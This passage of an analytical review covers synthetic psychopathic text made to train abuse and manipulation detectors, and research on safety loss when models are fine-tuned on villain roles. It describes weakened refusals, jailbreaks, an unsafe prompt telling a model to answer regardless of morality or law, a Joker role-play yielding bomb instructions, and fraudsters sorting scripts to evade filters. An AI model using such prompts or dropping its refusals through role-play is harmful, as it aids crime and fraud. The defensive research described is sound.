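The pipeline's design probably favors one kind of sentence, openly cruel or manipulative, over the other, but Neuman and colleagues do not report such a bias. They do not count how many of the 1,735 sentences are of each kind, and they run no experiment without the filters or the ranking.

The earlier invented message that begins "Your dog died, so what?" contains "died" and nothing friendly, so it should pass the sentiment rule easily. The message about the secret loan contains "kind" and "please" and would probably fail, although it is more likely to cost somebody money. Manipulators depend on flattery, sympathy and reassurance, all of which count as positive.

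Some manipulative sentences, such as "Your sister is jealous and she'll only hurt you", would be negative enough to pass the filter, since isolating a victim often involves disparaging other people. But they would compete for the 50 places with sentences about killing and torture, under a score in which half the words concern violence or crime and only four concern deceit or influence. The sentences about manipulation that score well are likely to be boasts, such as "I manipulate people and terrify them", which don't show how the speaker does it.

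If filtering and ranking each moderately favour the same kind of sentence, together they can favour it strongly, because the advantage gained at one stage multiplies the advantage gained at the next. In an invented example, 100 of 200 completions are openly cruel and 100 are manipulative. If the filters pass 80 of the cruel sentences and 30 of the manipulative ones, and the ranking keeps 44 and 6 of these, the final 50 are 88 per cent cruel. Dexter's seeds had already tilted the output towards open callousness before filtering began.

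Real abusers' messages give some support to the worry about sentiment. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, studied the collection of online chats that Neuman and colleagues drew on to test Dexter. It includes 5,753 conversations with sexual groomers. DistilBERT, a small language model, classed the groomers' tone as positive in 47 per cent of these conversations, compared with 26 per cent of the conversations without a groomer. A rule that kept only negative text would therefore have discarded nearly half of the groomers' conversations.

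The comparison is rough. Hamm and McKeever gave DistilBERT only the groomer's side of each grooming conversation but both sides of the others, and the supposed children were adults trying to catch offenders. DistilBERT is also a different tool from NLTK, and it classified whole conversations, while Dexter's filter worked on single sentences. Even so, DistilBERT classified more than half of the groomers' conversations as negative, so the sentiment rule would not have removed all the grooming content.

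### Classifiers, reward models and judges

Dexter's score needed one expert and a word list, but no labelled examples. Other selectors need more data or computing power, and some can capture things that a word list misses.

LAMBADA uses a trained classifier to select sentences. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues compare this to voting twice, since GPT-2 and the classifier must agree on a sentence's label. They call ranking by the classifier's confidence conservative because it favors sentences that best fit what the classifier has already learned. A classifier trained on only 20 examples of a psychopath's beliefs would tend to rank near copies of them highest.

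When Neuman and colleagues compared LAMBADA with Dexter, they generated 17,000 sentences with LAMBADA and picked the best 1,700 using their own psychopathic vector instead of the classifier's confidence. The comparison is therefore little help in judging which selection method is better.

Psychopathic utterances in Neuman and Cohen's later GPT-4 data set often sounded narcissistic as well, so to choose training examples they subtracted each utterance's narcissism rating from its psychopathy rating and picked the 15 utterances with the largest difference. A classifier trained on 15 examples of each personality type scored 68 per cent on the remaining psychopathic utterances, its worst result, and 91 per cent on the depressive ones. Subtraction gives cleaner categories, but it also excludes speakers who are both grandiose and exploitative, a combination that is not rare.

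A reward model is a model trained to predict how good a reply is, usually from people's past ratings. Developers built reward models to train assistants, but the same predictions can rank finished text. In best-of-N sampling, the software generates $N$ replies to a prompt $x$ and returns the one with the highest predicted reward $r$:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1, \ldots, N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Rejection sampling works in a similar way but keeps every reply above a threshold, often for further training. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it on 4,886 dialogue samples involving 21 villainous characters. They generated 20 responses to each sample and kept those that a reward model rated as safe enough. As they raised the threshold, the model trained on the remaining responses became steadily safer and slightly worse at playing its roles. The reward model receives the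 user's question and the reply but no description of the character, so a given exchange gets the same safety score whichever character is speaking.

Generating more candidates doesn't help if the score used to rank them is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that a larger $N$ makes it easier to find replies that exploit a reward model's mistakes. The same applies to Dexter's word list. With 2,000 completions per seed instead of 200, the best 50 would have higher scores, but they would probably read more like crime reporting without sounding any more like real psychopaths.

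A language model can also act as a judge. It receives a sentence or a scene together with written instructions, and it can consider who is speaking, to whom and for what purpose. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, used such judges to measure how faithfully models play fictional characters. The judge lists every inconsistency in a performance and gives each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is then

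$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the worst single one and $T$ is the number of turns that the character speaks.

One of their test scenes features Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen trying to charm her way into a rival's tower. GLM-4.6 gave her calculated smiles and subtle provocations, and the judge found one inconsistency, of severity 4. Claude Opus 4.1 had her snarl and shout insults, and the judge found two, of severity 5 and 3. Before the bonus for turns, these ratings give GLM-4.6 a score of 2.6 and Claude 0.5. Open rage lost points because it was out of character. Dexter's sentiment rule and word list would probably have favored the snarling version.

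Yi and colleagues used the score to compare models, not to select training text. Using it for selection would require care, because ten extra turns add 1.5 points, enough to offset the penalty for three points of severity. A program that kept the highest-scoring text would therefore tend to favour longer villain dialogues. Filtering also cannot supply writing that the generator never produces. Across the models that Yi and colleagues tested, average scores fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains, and a common failure was to replace scheming with plain aggression.

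It is also unclear how far to trust the judges. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, gave models a short exchange from a novel, a screenplay or an educational video and asked which of four or five people was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for human participants. The test was deliberately hard for models, because Zhou and colleagues had discarded every case that another language model found easy. Several models nearly always had the right speaker among their top two guesses. But Zhou and colleagues also found that the models tended to rely on surface cues such as speaking style. A judge that relies on such cues could mistake a warm manipulator for a kind person, much as a sentiment filter would.

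Newer judge models agree more closely with human raters. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's ratings of role-play correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, close to the 0.88 correlation between the annotators. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority of three annotators in 90 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the aspect of the character being judged. Both studies concern the general quality of role-play, so their figures may not apply to hidden manipulation, which people often miss.

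Another difficulty is that model judges favour text from their own model family, according to evidence cited by Zhou and colleagues. Neuman and Cohen ran this risk when they had GPT-4 rate its own utterances. They used its verdicts only as a check, so the published data set still includes the psychopathic utterances it rejected.

### Reversing the score

A list of sentences sorted by similarity to the psychopathic vector has two ends. Neuman and colleagues used both. To train a classifier they needed ordinary sentences as well as psychopathic ones, so they drew 8,000 random sentences from various Reddit forums, applied the same filters and kept the 1,700 with the lowest scores. Mathematically, they only had to change the sign:

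$$\text{persona selector: } \max \cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{t}) \qquad \text{safety filter: } \max \bigl(-\cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{t})\bigr)$$

A company that wanted a civil chatbot could reverse the score to choose the least psychopathic of several replies. Tang and colleagues used rejection sampling to keep responses above a safety threshold, but someone with the same reward model could just as easily keep the ones below it.

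In the 2015 study, Neuman, Assaf and colleagues had already used this kind of score for protection. They compared writings by six school shooters with the blogs of 6,056 young men, scoring every text against 13 short word lists for traits such as narcissism and vengefulness. They combined the scores into a ranking for an investigator to read from the top, and all six shooters appeared in the first 210 texts, about 3 per cent of the total. This would greatly reduce the investigator's reading, but the other 204 texts came from bloggers in the comparison group. Six shooters are far too few to show how the method would perform on new cases, and the team cautions that the rate of false alarms is unknown.

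A score that misses some kinds of manipulation still misses them when it is reversed. In the three-coordinate example, the threatening lie now scores −0.96 and the affectionate lie −0.36, so a safety filter would choose the affectionate lie because of the same gentleness that counted against it in the persona selector. Dexter's ordinary sentences also had to pass the sentiment rule, so a classifier trained on the two sets would have almost no friendly text to learn from and little chance to learn how sincere warmth differs from the exploitative kind.

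Commercial safety filters have shown a similar weakness. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested three moderation tools on artificial conversations from romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster builds an online relationship before steering the victim towards a fake investment. GPT-4.1 wrote the 250 conversations, each covering seven days of friendly chat and ending before any request for money. To keep the set realistic, GPT-4.1 checked the conversations for the expected tactics, and three human experts reviewed 40 per cent of them.

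| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |

Even the few flags on romance baiting were mistakes. OpenAI's tool, for example, classed an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did well on tax scams, which contain urgent threats, but the OpenAI and Google tools mainly detect toxic language and missed every scam. Romance scams are hard for all three tools to catch because much of the early chat is harmless when read one message at a time. A filter that flagged it would also flag messages between many real couples.

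*Love, Lies, and Language Models* therefore recommends examining how a whole conversation develops, for instance whether intimacy grows unusually fast and the talk then turns to money. A program that scored conversations this way could detect manipulation that Dexter's word list would miss. A fraudster who obtained the program could also use it to sort hundreds of generated scripts, keeping the high-scoring ones as the most complete examples of the technique or the low-scoring ones as the least likely to be flagged.

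## What classifier tests show about the generated text

Neuman and colleagues had no large body of psychopaths' writing to compare with Dexter's sentences, so they trained a classifier on the sentences and checked whether it could pick out abusive or unfeeling people in real conversations. If it could, the sentences presumably had something in common with the way such people write.

The classifier was BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018 and that is better at sorting text than writing it. Its training data consisted of 1,700 Dexter sentences as examples of psychopathic language and 1,700 low-scoring Reddit sentences as examples of ordinary language. GPT-2 wrote all the Dexter sentences and people wrote all the Reddit ones, so BERT could partly succeed in training by learning to recognise GPT-2's style. That shortcut would not help with the test data, which people wrote,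 so it is more likely to have lowered the results than inflated them.

### Three stand-ins for psychopathy

| Test data | Positive class | Negative class | Supposed link to psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online chats | 142 sexual predators | 97,689 other users | Manipulation and lack of empathy |
| Mental-health support | 2,037 replies rated 0 for empathy | 152 replies rated 2 | Lack of empathy |
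| Cyberbullying | 12,168 toxic messages | 14,874 other messages | Sadism |

The subject of each dataset only partly overlaps with psychopathy. Sexual offending correlates with psychopathic traits, but many offenders are not psychopaths. A support worker who answers a distressed person with "Have you called your doctor?" might get the lowest empathy rating without being callous, and Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that a rating of 0 does not imply a strongly negative personality. The cyberbullying labels record toxicity, which mostly means open hostility.

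### How the scoring works

BERT gives each sentence $s$ a number $p(s)$ between 0 and 1, which is roughly its estimate of the probability that the sentence is psychopathic. The PsychoScore of a user $u$ who wrote $m$ sentences is the average:

$$\text{PsychoScore}(u) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(s_i)$$

Averaging the sentence scores keeps one odd sentence from determining a person's score, but it also dilutes rare warning signs. If a groomer writes 95 friendly sentences that score 0.1 and five threatening ones that score 0.9, his PsychoScore is only 0.14.

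A second program, a support vector machine (SVM), then learns which scores should count as positive. It learns this from labelled cases in the same dataset as the test cases, so Dexter reduces but does not eliminate the need for real labelled examples.

Because the classes were so unequal in size, the team drew 100 cases at random from each, used 80 per cent of them to fit the SVM and tested it on the remaining 40. They did this five times. With only 142 predators to draw from, the five samples must overlap heavily, so the results probably vary less between rounds than they would with new offenders each time.

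The team reports macro F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and recall, $R$, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags. For each class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' scores. On balanced data, guessing at random gives about 0.5. A classifier that flags everybody gets 0.67 for the positive class and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.33.

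### Results with and without offensive-language data

The best version of the classifier had an extra stage of training. Before it saw any Dexter sentences, BERT learned from OffensEval, a competition dataset of roughly 10,000 social media texts that people had labelled as offensive or not. To judge what Dexter adds, the right comparison is therefore with BERT trained on OffensEval alone. These are the macro F1 scores, with their spread:

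| Training text | Predators | Low empathy | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, then Dexter | 0.91 ± 0.029 | 0.70 ± 0.083 | 0.87 ± 0.048 |
| OffensEval only | 0.90 ± 0.035 | 0.64 ± 0.081 | 0.88 ± 0.044 |
| Dexter only | 0.90 ± 0.037 | 0.54 ± 0.077 | 0.77 ± 0.051 |

Adding Dexter made practically no difference to detecting predators or cyberbullying. Neuman and colleagues expected this because both datasets contain plenty of offensive language, and they consider the gain on empathy more informative. That gain may be real, but it is smaller than the spread of either score and amounts to two or three of the 40 test cases in each round. BERT trained on Dexter's sentences alone did little better than chance on empathy. If those sentences helped BERT recognise coldness, they did so only in combination with the human-labelled posts.

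The result on predators with Dexter alone is the most encouraging for synthetic text, because a classifier trained on no labelled abuse before the SVM stage matched one trained on thousands of labelled posts. This is slightly surprising, since Dexter's filters and word list favour open cruelty, while groomers are often friendly. But a classifier trained to spot offensive posts did equally well, which suggests that these predators were fairly easy to distinguish from other users by features that have little to do with manipulation, such as sexual vocabulary.

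The length of the chats might also have helped the team's SVM identify groomers. An average over hundreds of sentences tends to be closer to a typical value than an average over three. The SVM could learn to pick out a middle band of scores as well as a high one, so if groomers wrote much more than other users, it could have identified some of them just by how much they wrote. Comparing groomers only with users who wrote about as much would show whether it did.

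Balanced samples also make the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. With a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.87, the best version wrongly flags about 7.6 per cent of ordinary users. At those rates, it would flag about 124 of the 142 predators in the whole collection and some 7,400 other people, or about 60 false alarms for each predator caught.

### Which step does the work

Neuman and colleagues also trained BERT on text from incomplete or rival pipelines. One version skipped the fine-tuning on villains and forum posts and gave the 40 seeds to the original GPT-2. Another skipped generation altogether, and filtered and ranked the harvested human text directly. The rivals were LAMBADA and LeakGAN, an older text generator that learns by competing against a second network. None of the versions in this table had the extra OffensEval training:

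| Source of the positive sentences | Predators | Low empathy | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dexter pipeline | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Dexter without fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Harvested human text, filtered and ranked | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| LAMBADA | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| LeakGAN | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Fine-tuning on 1.3 million tokens of villain text and forum posts raised two of the scores by 0.02, well within the spread, and left the third unchanged. But it greatly changed the model's writing, as its replies to the hunter prompt show. A classifier trained on the milder text did almost as well, so such tests are a poor measure of how dark a persona is.

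The harvested text did much worse, although it came from the sources that were supposed to supply the psychopathic voice. With this text, the classifier had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.51 on the predator data, so it flagged nearly everyone. Filtering and ranking alone therefore cannot explain Dexter's results. The seeds probably matter a great deal, because every completion starts from a first-person statement about harm, selfishness or contempt, whereas a forum post may be about anything.

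LAMBADA complicates this explanation because it used the same 40 seeds and the same ranking but still failed on the predators, probably because its output was less varied. It trained GPT-2 on the seeds themselves, which encourages near copies, while Dexter used them as openings for a model that could still generate a wide range of text. The seeds and the selection therefore seem to account for most of the measured benefit, provided that the generator's output remains varied. The team did not test the seeds without the selection, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

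Poor synthetic text can also make a classifier worse. Training on OffensEval alone gave a score of 0.90 on the predators, but adding LAMBADA's sentences reduced it to 0.80, and adding LeakGAN's reduced it to 0.51. More human data did not necessarily help either, as BERT scored only 0.69 when trained on OffensEval and two other competition datasets together.

### Limits of the stand-ins

The predator chats are a questionable sample of grooming, because the supposed children were adult decoys. The review *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025) warns that relying on decoys may introduce biases that do not reflect real grooming. A decoy wants the offender to incriminate himself, and may tolerate or invite remarks that would frighten a child away. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) cites evidence that real victims, police officers and decoys use different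 language in chats, and notes that current models do not account for these differences.

No panel of clinicians rated Dexter's final sentences. Neuman and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to have a group of personality experts converse with the model. The classifier scores therefore do not show whether a clinician would find the sentences psychopathic.

The scores also don't measure how much harm the text could do to a reader. A patient, affectionate request for money could do great harm without raising a toxicity classifier's score.

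### Later detectors of open hostility

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a hate-speech project, is the closest recent parallel to Dexter. It used GPT-4o to describe the likely speaker behind each of 305,616 hateful posts from the 4chan forum, removed near duplicates and added 200,000 general-purpose personas. From this pool, it selected 2,285 personas that differed from one another as much as possible. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each persona expressed positive or negative views about 34 groups, such as Muslims or women.

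Dexter's designers assumed that any text that passed their filters was psychopathic. Zhang and colleagues instead had six automatic judges label all 791,283 monologues, and counted a monologue as hateful only if at least four labelled it hateful. Of the monologues, 13.9 per cent met that threshold. They then built a training set of 67,452 monologues, half hateful and half not. The same models had written both halves, so a classifier could not tell them apart merely by recognising machine-written text.

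A small classifier trained on this set reached an average F1 of 77.5 per cent on four outside benchmarks, three of which consist of text that people wrote. Training on the same set raised the score of a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.7 to 78.4 per cent. Human raters gave the monologues 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for real posts. This is good evidence that text from synthetic personas can help a detector recognise hostility from real people. Variety seems to be part of the reason, as in Dexter's case. GPT-4o-mini's output covered a wider range of meanings when it wrote as a persona than when asked directly for negative content.

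Synthetic chats were a fairly close substitute for human ones in training a classifier to detect cyberbullying. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on synthetic chats between teenagers and tested it on chats that students had role-played. It classified 75.8 per cent of messages correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent after training on the students' chats.

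A follow-up study, *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible reason for the gap. It found that synthetic chats preserve the broad structure of bullying, including who takes part and who has power over whom, but are less accurate in the details. GPT toned down the harmful content, Grok exaggerated the aggression, and Llama came closest overall but blurred the differences between roles. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) warns that synthetic abuse can carry or amplify a model's existing biases, and calls for careful checks before anyone trains on it.

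Vocabulary is another weakness. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models add insults to neutral sentences, then used the pairs to train a detoxification model, which rewrites offensive sentences politely. It scored at best 0.459 on a combined measure of quality, compared with 0.481 for a model trained on human insults. The score fell as low as 0.322 when the insults were added to negative film reviews instead. Because the study tested rewriting, its results bear on detectors only indirectly.

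Pletenev and colleagues attribute the drop in classifier performance to a narrow range of insults. One model used the same expletive 15,413 times, more than twice as often as people used their most common one. But repetition cannot be the whole cause, because the sets based on film reviews gave much worse results than the other synthetic sets despite generally containing a wider range of insults. Adding abuse to an already negative review often distorted its meaning, which probably explains much of the larger drop for those sets.

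### Later detectors of manipulation

A classifier that detects hostility well may not detect manipulation well, and realistic test data for manipulation is scarce. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* that the main existing dataset, MentalManip, consists of film dialogue. They therefore collected 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos and had students judge whether each was manipulative.

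To enlarge the training data, the researchers had a language model create new dialogues by combining and altering pairs of human-labelled ones that shared a label. Evaluators found that 186 of 200 generated dialogues kept the right label. On the video dialogues, a small model trained with this extra material reached a macro F1 of 0.738, compared with 0.621 without it. GPT-5, which received no special training, scored 0.525.

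Some of that gain may come from more training data. In a separate comparison, the original data gave 0.581, repeating existing dialogues gave 0.621, and adding the same number of synthetic dialogues gave 0.659. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from repetition alone. Gao and colleagues also tested on dialogues whose three annotators had all agreed, which leaves out the ambiguous cases. Even so, this is the best evidence here that synthetic text helps to detect manipulation in unscripted speech. The method still starts from real examples with human labels, which Dexter was meant to do without.

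In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 6,171 conversations about violence against women and girls, basing the plots on official crime definitions and patterns from 410 reviews of domestic homicides. Each of the 200 stories develops over many conversations, so control and isolation can build up gradually. Although the team deliberately made some of the abuser's messages harsher, a toxicity detector gave the conversations an average score of only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that a filter for toxic language would miss much of this abuse.

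Transfer to human text was modest. Lyu and colleagues trained models to predict how far the abuse would escalate in the next conversation, then used them to predict which real online discussions would end in a personal attack. The best model's AUROC was 0.643, which means it would rank a discussion that ended in an attack as riskier than one that did not about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The task was hard because arguments between strangers differ greatly from partner abuse.

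A detector trained on the synthetic conversations and then on 500 examples from MentalManip only matched a detector that had never seen the synthetic text when both were tested on MentalManip. It did much better on the synthetic conversations. Training on the synthetic conversations thus brought no measured gain on text written by people, and that text was film dialogue rather than real conversation.

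Fraud detectors face a similar problem. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) introduced 3,201 synthetic conversations covering eight kinds of scam against older people. The paper warns that the conversations may miss the emotional dynamics of real elderly victims. The two larger neural models tested on the dataset also overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training conversations that did not help with new ones. The paper suggests that the dataset may be too small to train such models well.

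## Fine-tuning on villains: role fidelity and safety

OpenAI never trained GPT-2, the model behind Dexter, to refuse anything, so fine-tuning it on villains could not weaken its refusals. Developers of modern chat models do train them to decline harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and role fidelity is how closely its text matches the character it is playing. Studies since 2025 suggest that training on villains lowers a model's refusal rate but raises its role fidelity when playing villains, and that safety training seems to reduce that fidelity.

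### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of a small model, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on the dialogue of a single character. The characters come from the RoleBench dataset and range from the physicist Stephen Hawking to Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films. RoleBench consists of general instructions and questions about the characters' own lives, with answers in each character's voice. It is not a collection of harmful requests, so the study differs from work on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

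| Average of 95 models | Role-play score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.62 | 98.46% |
| After fine-tuning | 27.32 | 74.78% |

The refusal rates come from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The original model failed to refuse about eight of them, compared with about 131 for the average fine-tuned model.

The role-play score is ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and in a reference answer from the dataset. A higher score means that the model's wording is closer to RoleBench's, which is only a rough guide to whether a reader would find its portrayal of Freddy Krueger convincing.

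Fine-tuning reduced refusals far more for some characters than for others. The Freddy Krueger model refused only 23.5 per cent of harmful requests, and the model of Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 per cent. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9 per cent and the Queen Catherine model 94.0 per cent. Zhao and colleagues do not specify which requests these figures cover. The original model refused between 91 and 98 per cent of requests in the three sets they used, so the Queen Catherine model's refusal rate may have fallen by a few points or not at all.

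But villains can't account for the whole decline. Tang and colleagues classed 21 of the same 95 characters as villains. If all 21 villain models had stopped refusing entirely, the average refusal rate would have fallen by about 22 points. It fell by nearly 24, so some of the other models must have become less safe too. If the typical villain model was about halfway between Freddy and Gaston, the other 74 lost roughly 12 points each. The paper's title refers to one of these benign characters, Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. In the paper's opening example, a model playing Po uses his playful tone to justify a harmful action.

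The figure for Freddy may overstate the danger. The researchers measured refusals by asking GPT-4o whether each answer "explicitly rejects the user question". If Freddy responds to a request for bomb-making instructions by laughing and threatening the user, he hasn't explicitly rejected the question, so his answer counts the same as a full set of instructions even though it contains no information about bombs.

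### How SaRFT picks out risky lines

Zhao and colleagues also developed a remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It identifies the lines in a character's training data most likely to weaken the model's refusals and limits how much the model changes on those lines.

To find them, the researchers use the original model under three conditions. With no special prompt, it serves as the reference. With a prompt that describes the character, it becomes a weak role-player. For the unsafe version, they add instructions to be flattering, disrespectful and dishonest and to answer every question regardless of morality or law. Similar instructions had reduced the model's refusal rate on one set of requests from 91.4 to 63.3 per cent, without any training. For each answer in the training data, they calculate its probability under the three conditions, $p_{\text{ref}}$, $p_{\text{role}}$ and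 $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, and combine these into two scores:

$$s_{\text{role}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{role}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

Each score measures how much more likely the answer is under that prompt than with no prompt. SaRFT flags the answer as risky if $s_{\text{unsafe}}$ is larger than $s_{\text{role}}$.

Suppose that the reference model gives one of Gaston's boasts a probability of 0.001, the role-player 0.004 and the unsafe version 0.010. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller.) The role score is the logarithm of 4, about 1.4, and the unsafe score is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3, so SaRFT flags the boast. Both scores divide by the same reference probability, which cancels out when they are compared. In effect, SaRFT flags a line if the unsafe instructions make it more likely than the character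 description alone does.

SaRFT flagged about 41 per cent of Gaston's lines, 40 per cent of Freddy's, 27 per cent of Queen Catherine's and 20 per cent of Hawking's. In the samples the researchers read, Gaston's flagged lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than his other lines. The unsafe prompt covers flattery and dishonesty as well as disrespect, but Gaston's flagged lines, at least, were openly unpleasant.

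The flagged lines stay in the training data. The model trains on every line in the usual way, but the training software adds a penalty on the flagged set $D_h$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{D_h} p_{\text{new}} \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the new model's probabilities, $p_{\text{new}}$, have moved from those of the original, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and is zero if they have not moved. On a flagged line, the ordinary loss moves the model towards Gaston's words, while the KL term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps it closer to what the original model would have written.

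The researchers tested SaRFT on ten characters, four of them broadly positive, four negative and two mixed. These are the average refusal rates over the ten characters and three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

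On LLaMA, SaRFT restored a little under two thirds of the lost refusals, and the role-play score was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (26.91 and 26.62). The table also shows that the damage varied by model, since Gemma lost less than seven points and LLaMA lost 22 after training on the same characters.

When the researchers applied the KL term to randomly chosen lines instead of selected ones, LLaMA's refusal rate still rose to 82.86 per cent. About ten of the 14 points that SaRFT gained therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data, and about four came from choosing the right lines. The random version had a lower role-play score, 25.64, so the selection also helps preserve the character.

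Another approach leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adjusts its word probabilities while it writes. One such method, ROSE, kept refusals at 94.48 per cent, almost the original level, but reduced the role-play score to 23.67. A developer who cared mostly about safety might reasonably prefer it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced LLaMA's resistance from 78.8 to 46.1 per cent, and SaRFT brought it back to 62.5. But Qwen and Gemma became slightly more resistant after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers think their safety scores rose because the models had become less able to read the encrypted text and computer code in which some jailbreaks hide their requests.

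None of the models had more than nine billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how SaRFT would perform on larger ones. The later *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) instead uses role-play training to defend against jailbreaks, by fine-tuning a deliberately safe character into the model.

### Raising the share of villains

Comparing Freddy with Hawking leaves some doubt about the cause, because their training data differ in many ways besides villainy. Tang and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on 25,458 RoleBench dialogues and raising the villains' share from 0 to 50 per cent in ten-point steps, while keeping the total constant. As the share rose, the model's scores for avoiding offensiveness and bias fell consistently. Its scores for knowing its characters, matching their style and behaving as a negative character would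 in a group all rose.

This is good evidence that villain dialogue contributes to the trade-off, though the researchers chose the villains partly for their potential to produce biased or harmful content. The villains also include both killers such as Freddy Krueger and deceivers such as Tom Ripley, so the experiment can't separate the effect of callous dialogue from that of manipulative dialogue.

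The safety scores come from multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can recognise an insult or a prejudiced remark. A high or low score therefore doesn't establish whether the model would insult people or refuse to help with a crime. Both these scores and Zhao and colleagues' refusal rates got worse, which is some evidence that the decline in safety is real, since the two measures test quite different things.

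Tang and colleagues also report a trade-off across nine existing models, including GPT-4 Turbo, but this adds little evidence because they converted each model's safety and role-play results into two shares that add up to one. A larger safety share therefore means a smaller role-play share.

The paper's most useful idea is risk coupling, meaning that the danger rises when a question fits the character's history and motives. The same question may be safe with one character and risky with another. If a player asks the Joker about breakfast, the answer will probably be odd but harmless. In the paper's example, a game with the Joker leads to detailed bomb-making instructions, because explosives suit both the plot and the character.

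Coupling is hard to detect from the wording of the question. The researchers examined the internal activity of a fine-tuned model on 500 inputs. The inputs that led to safe and unsafe replies were mixed in the early layers and formed separate groups only in the later layers. The researchers conclude that coupling doesn't change the style or syntax of a question the way a typical harmful prompt does.

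GPT-4 wrote a library of typical risky exchanges for each villain, and the coupling degree $G$ of a new question is its average similarity to the entries in that library. However, GPT-4 was told to write confrontational and provocative questions, so a polite question would probably get a low score even if it suits the villain well, such as when a lonely user asks a fictional con man whether to mention an investment to the family.

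### Adaptive preferences

Tang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Dynamic Multi-Preference (ADMP), makes the model estimate, before it replies, how safe and how faithful to the character its reply should be. Two reward models score every training example, one for safety and one for role-play, and the researchers insert both scores into the text just before the character's answer. After fine-tuning, the model predicts the two scores from the character and the question, writes them at the start of its reply, and then writes an answer to match. In tests, replies with higher predicted safety scores tended to be safer.

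Strongly coupled questions are rare in the original data, so the researchers created more examples of them. For each one they drew a safety weight $w_s$ at random from a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mu = w_s^{\min} + (w_s^{\max} - w_s^{\min}) \cdot \text{sig}\bigl(k(G - 0.5)\bigr) \qquad \sigma = 1 - G$$

The function sig is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $k$ controls how steep it is. When a question fits the villain closely, $G$ is high, so the weight is usually high and varies little; a lower $G$ reduces the average weight and makes it vary more. The software converts the weight into target scores, the model generates replies to match them, and the replies that pass the rejection sampling described earlier go back into the training data. This extra stage is called coupling margin sampling (CMS).

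| Model and training | Role-play average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.550 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ADMP | 0.618 | 0.594 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ADMP and CMS | 0.633 | 0.649 |
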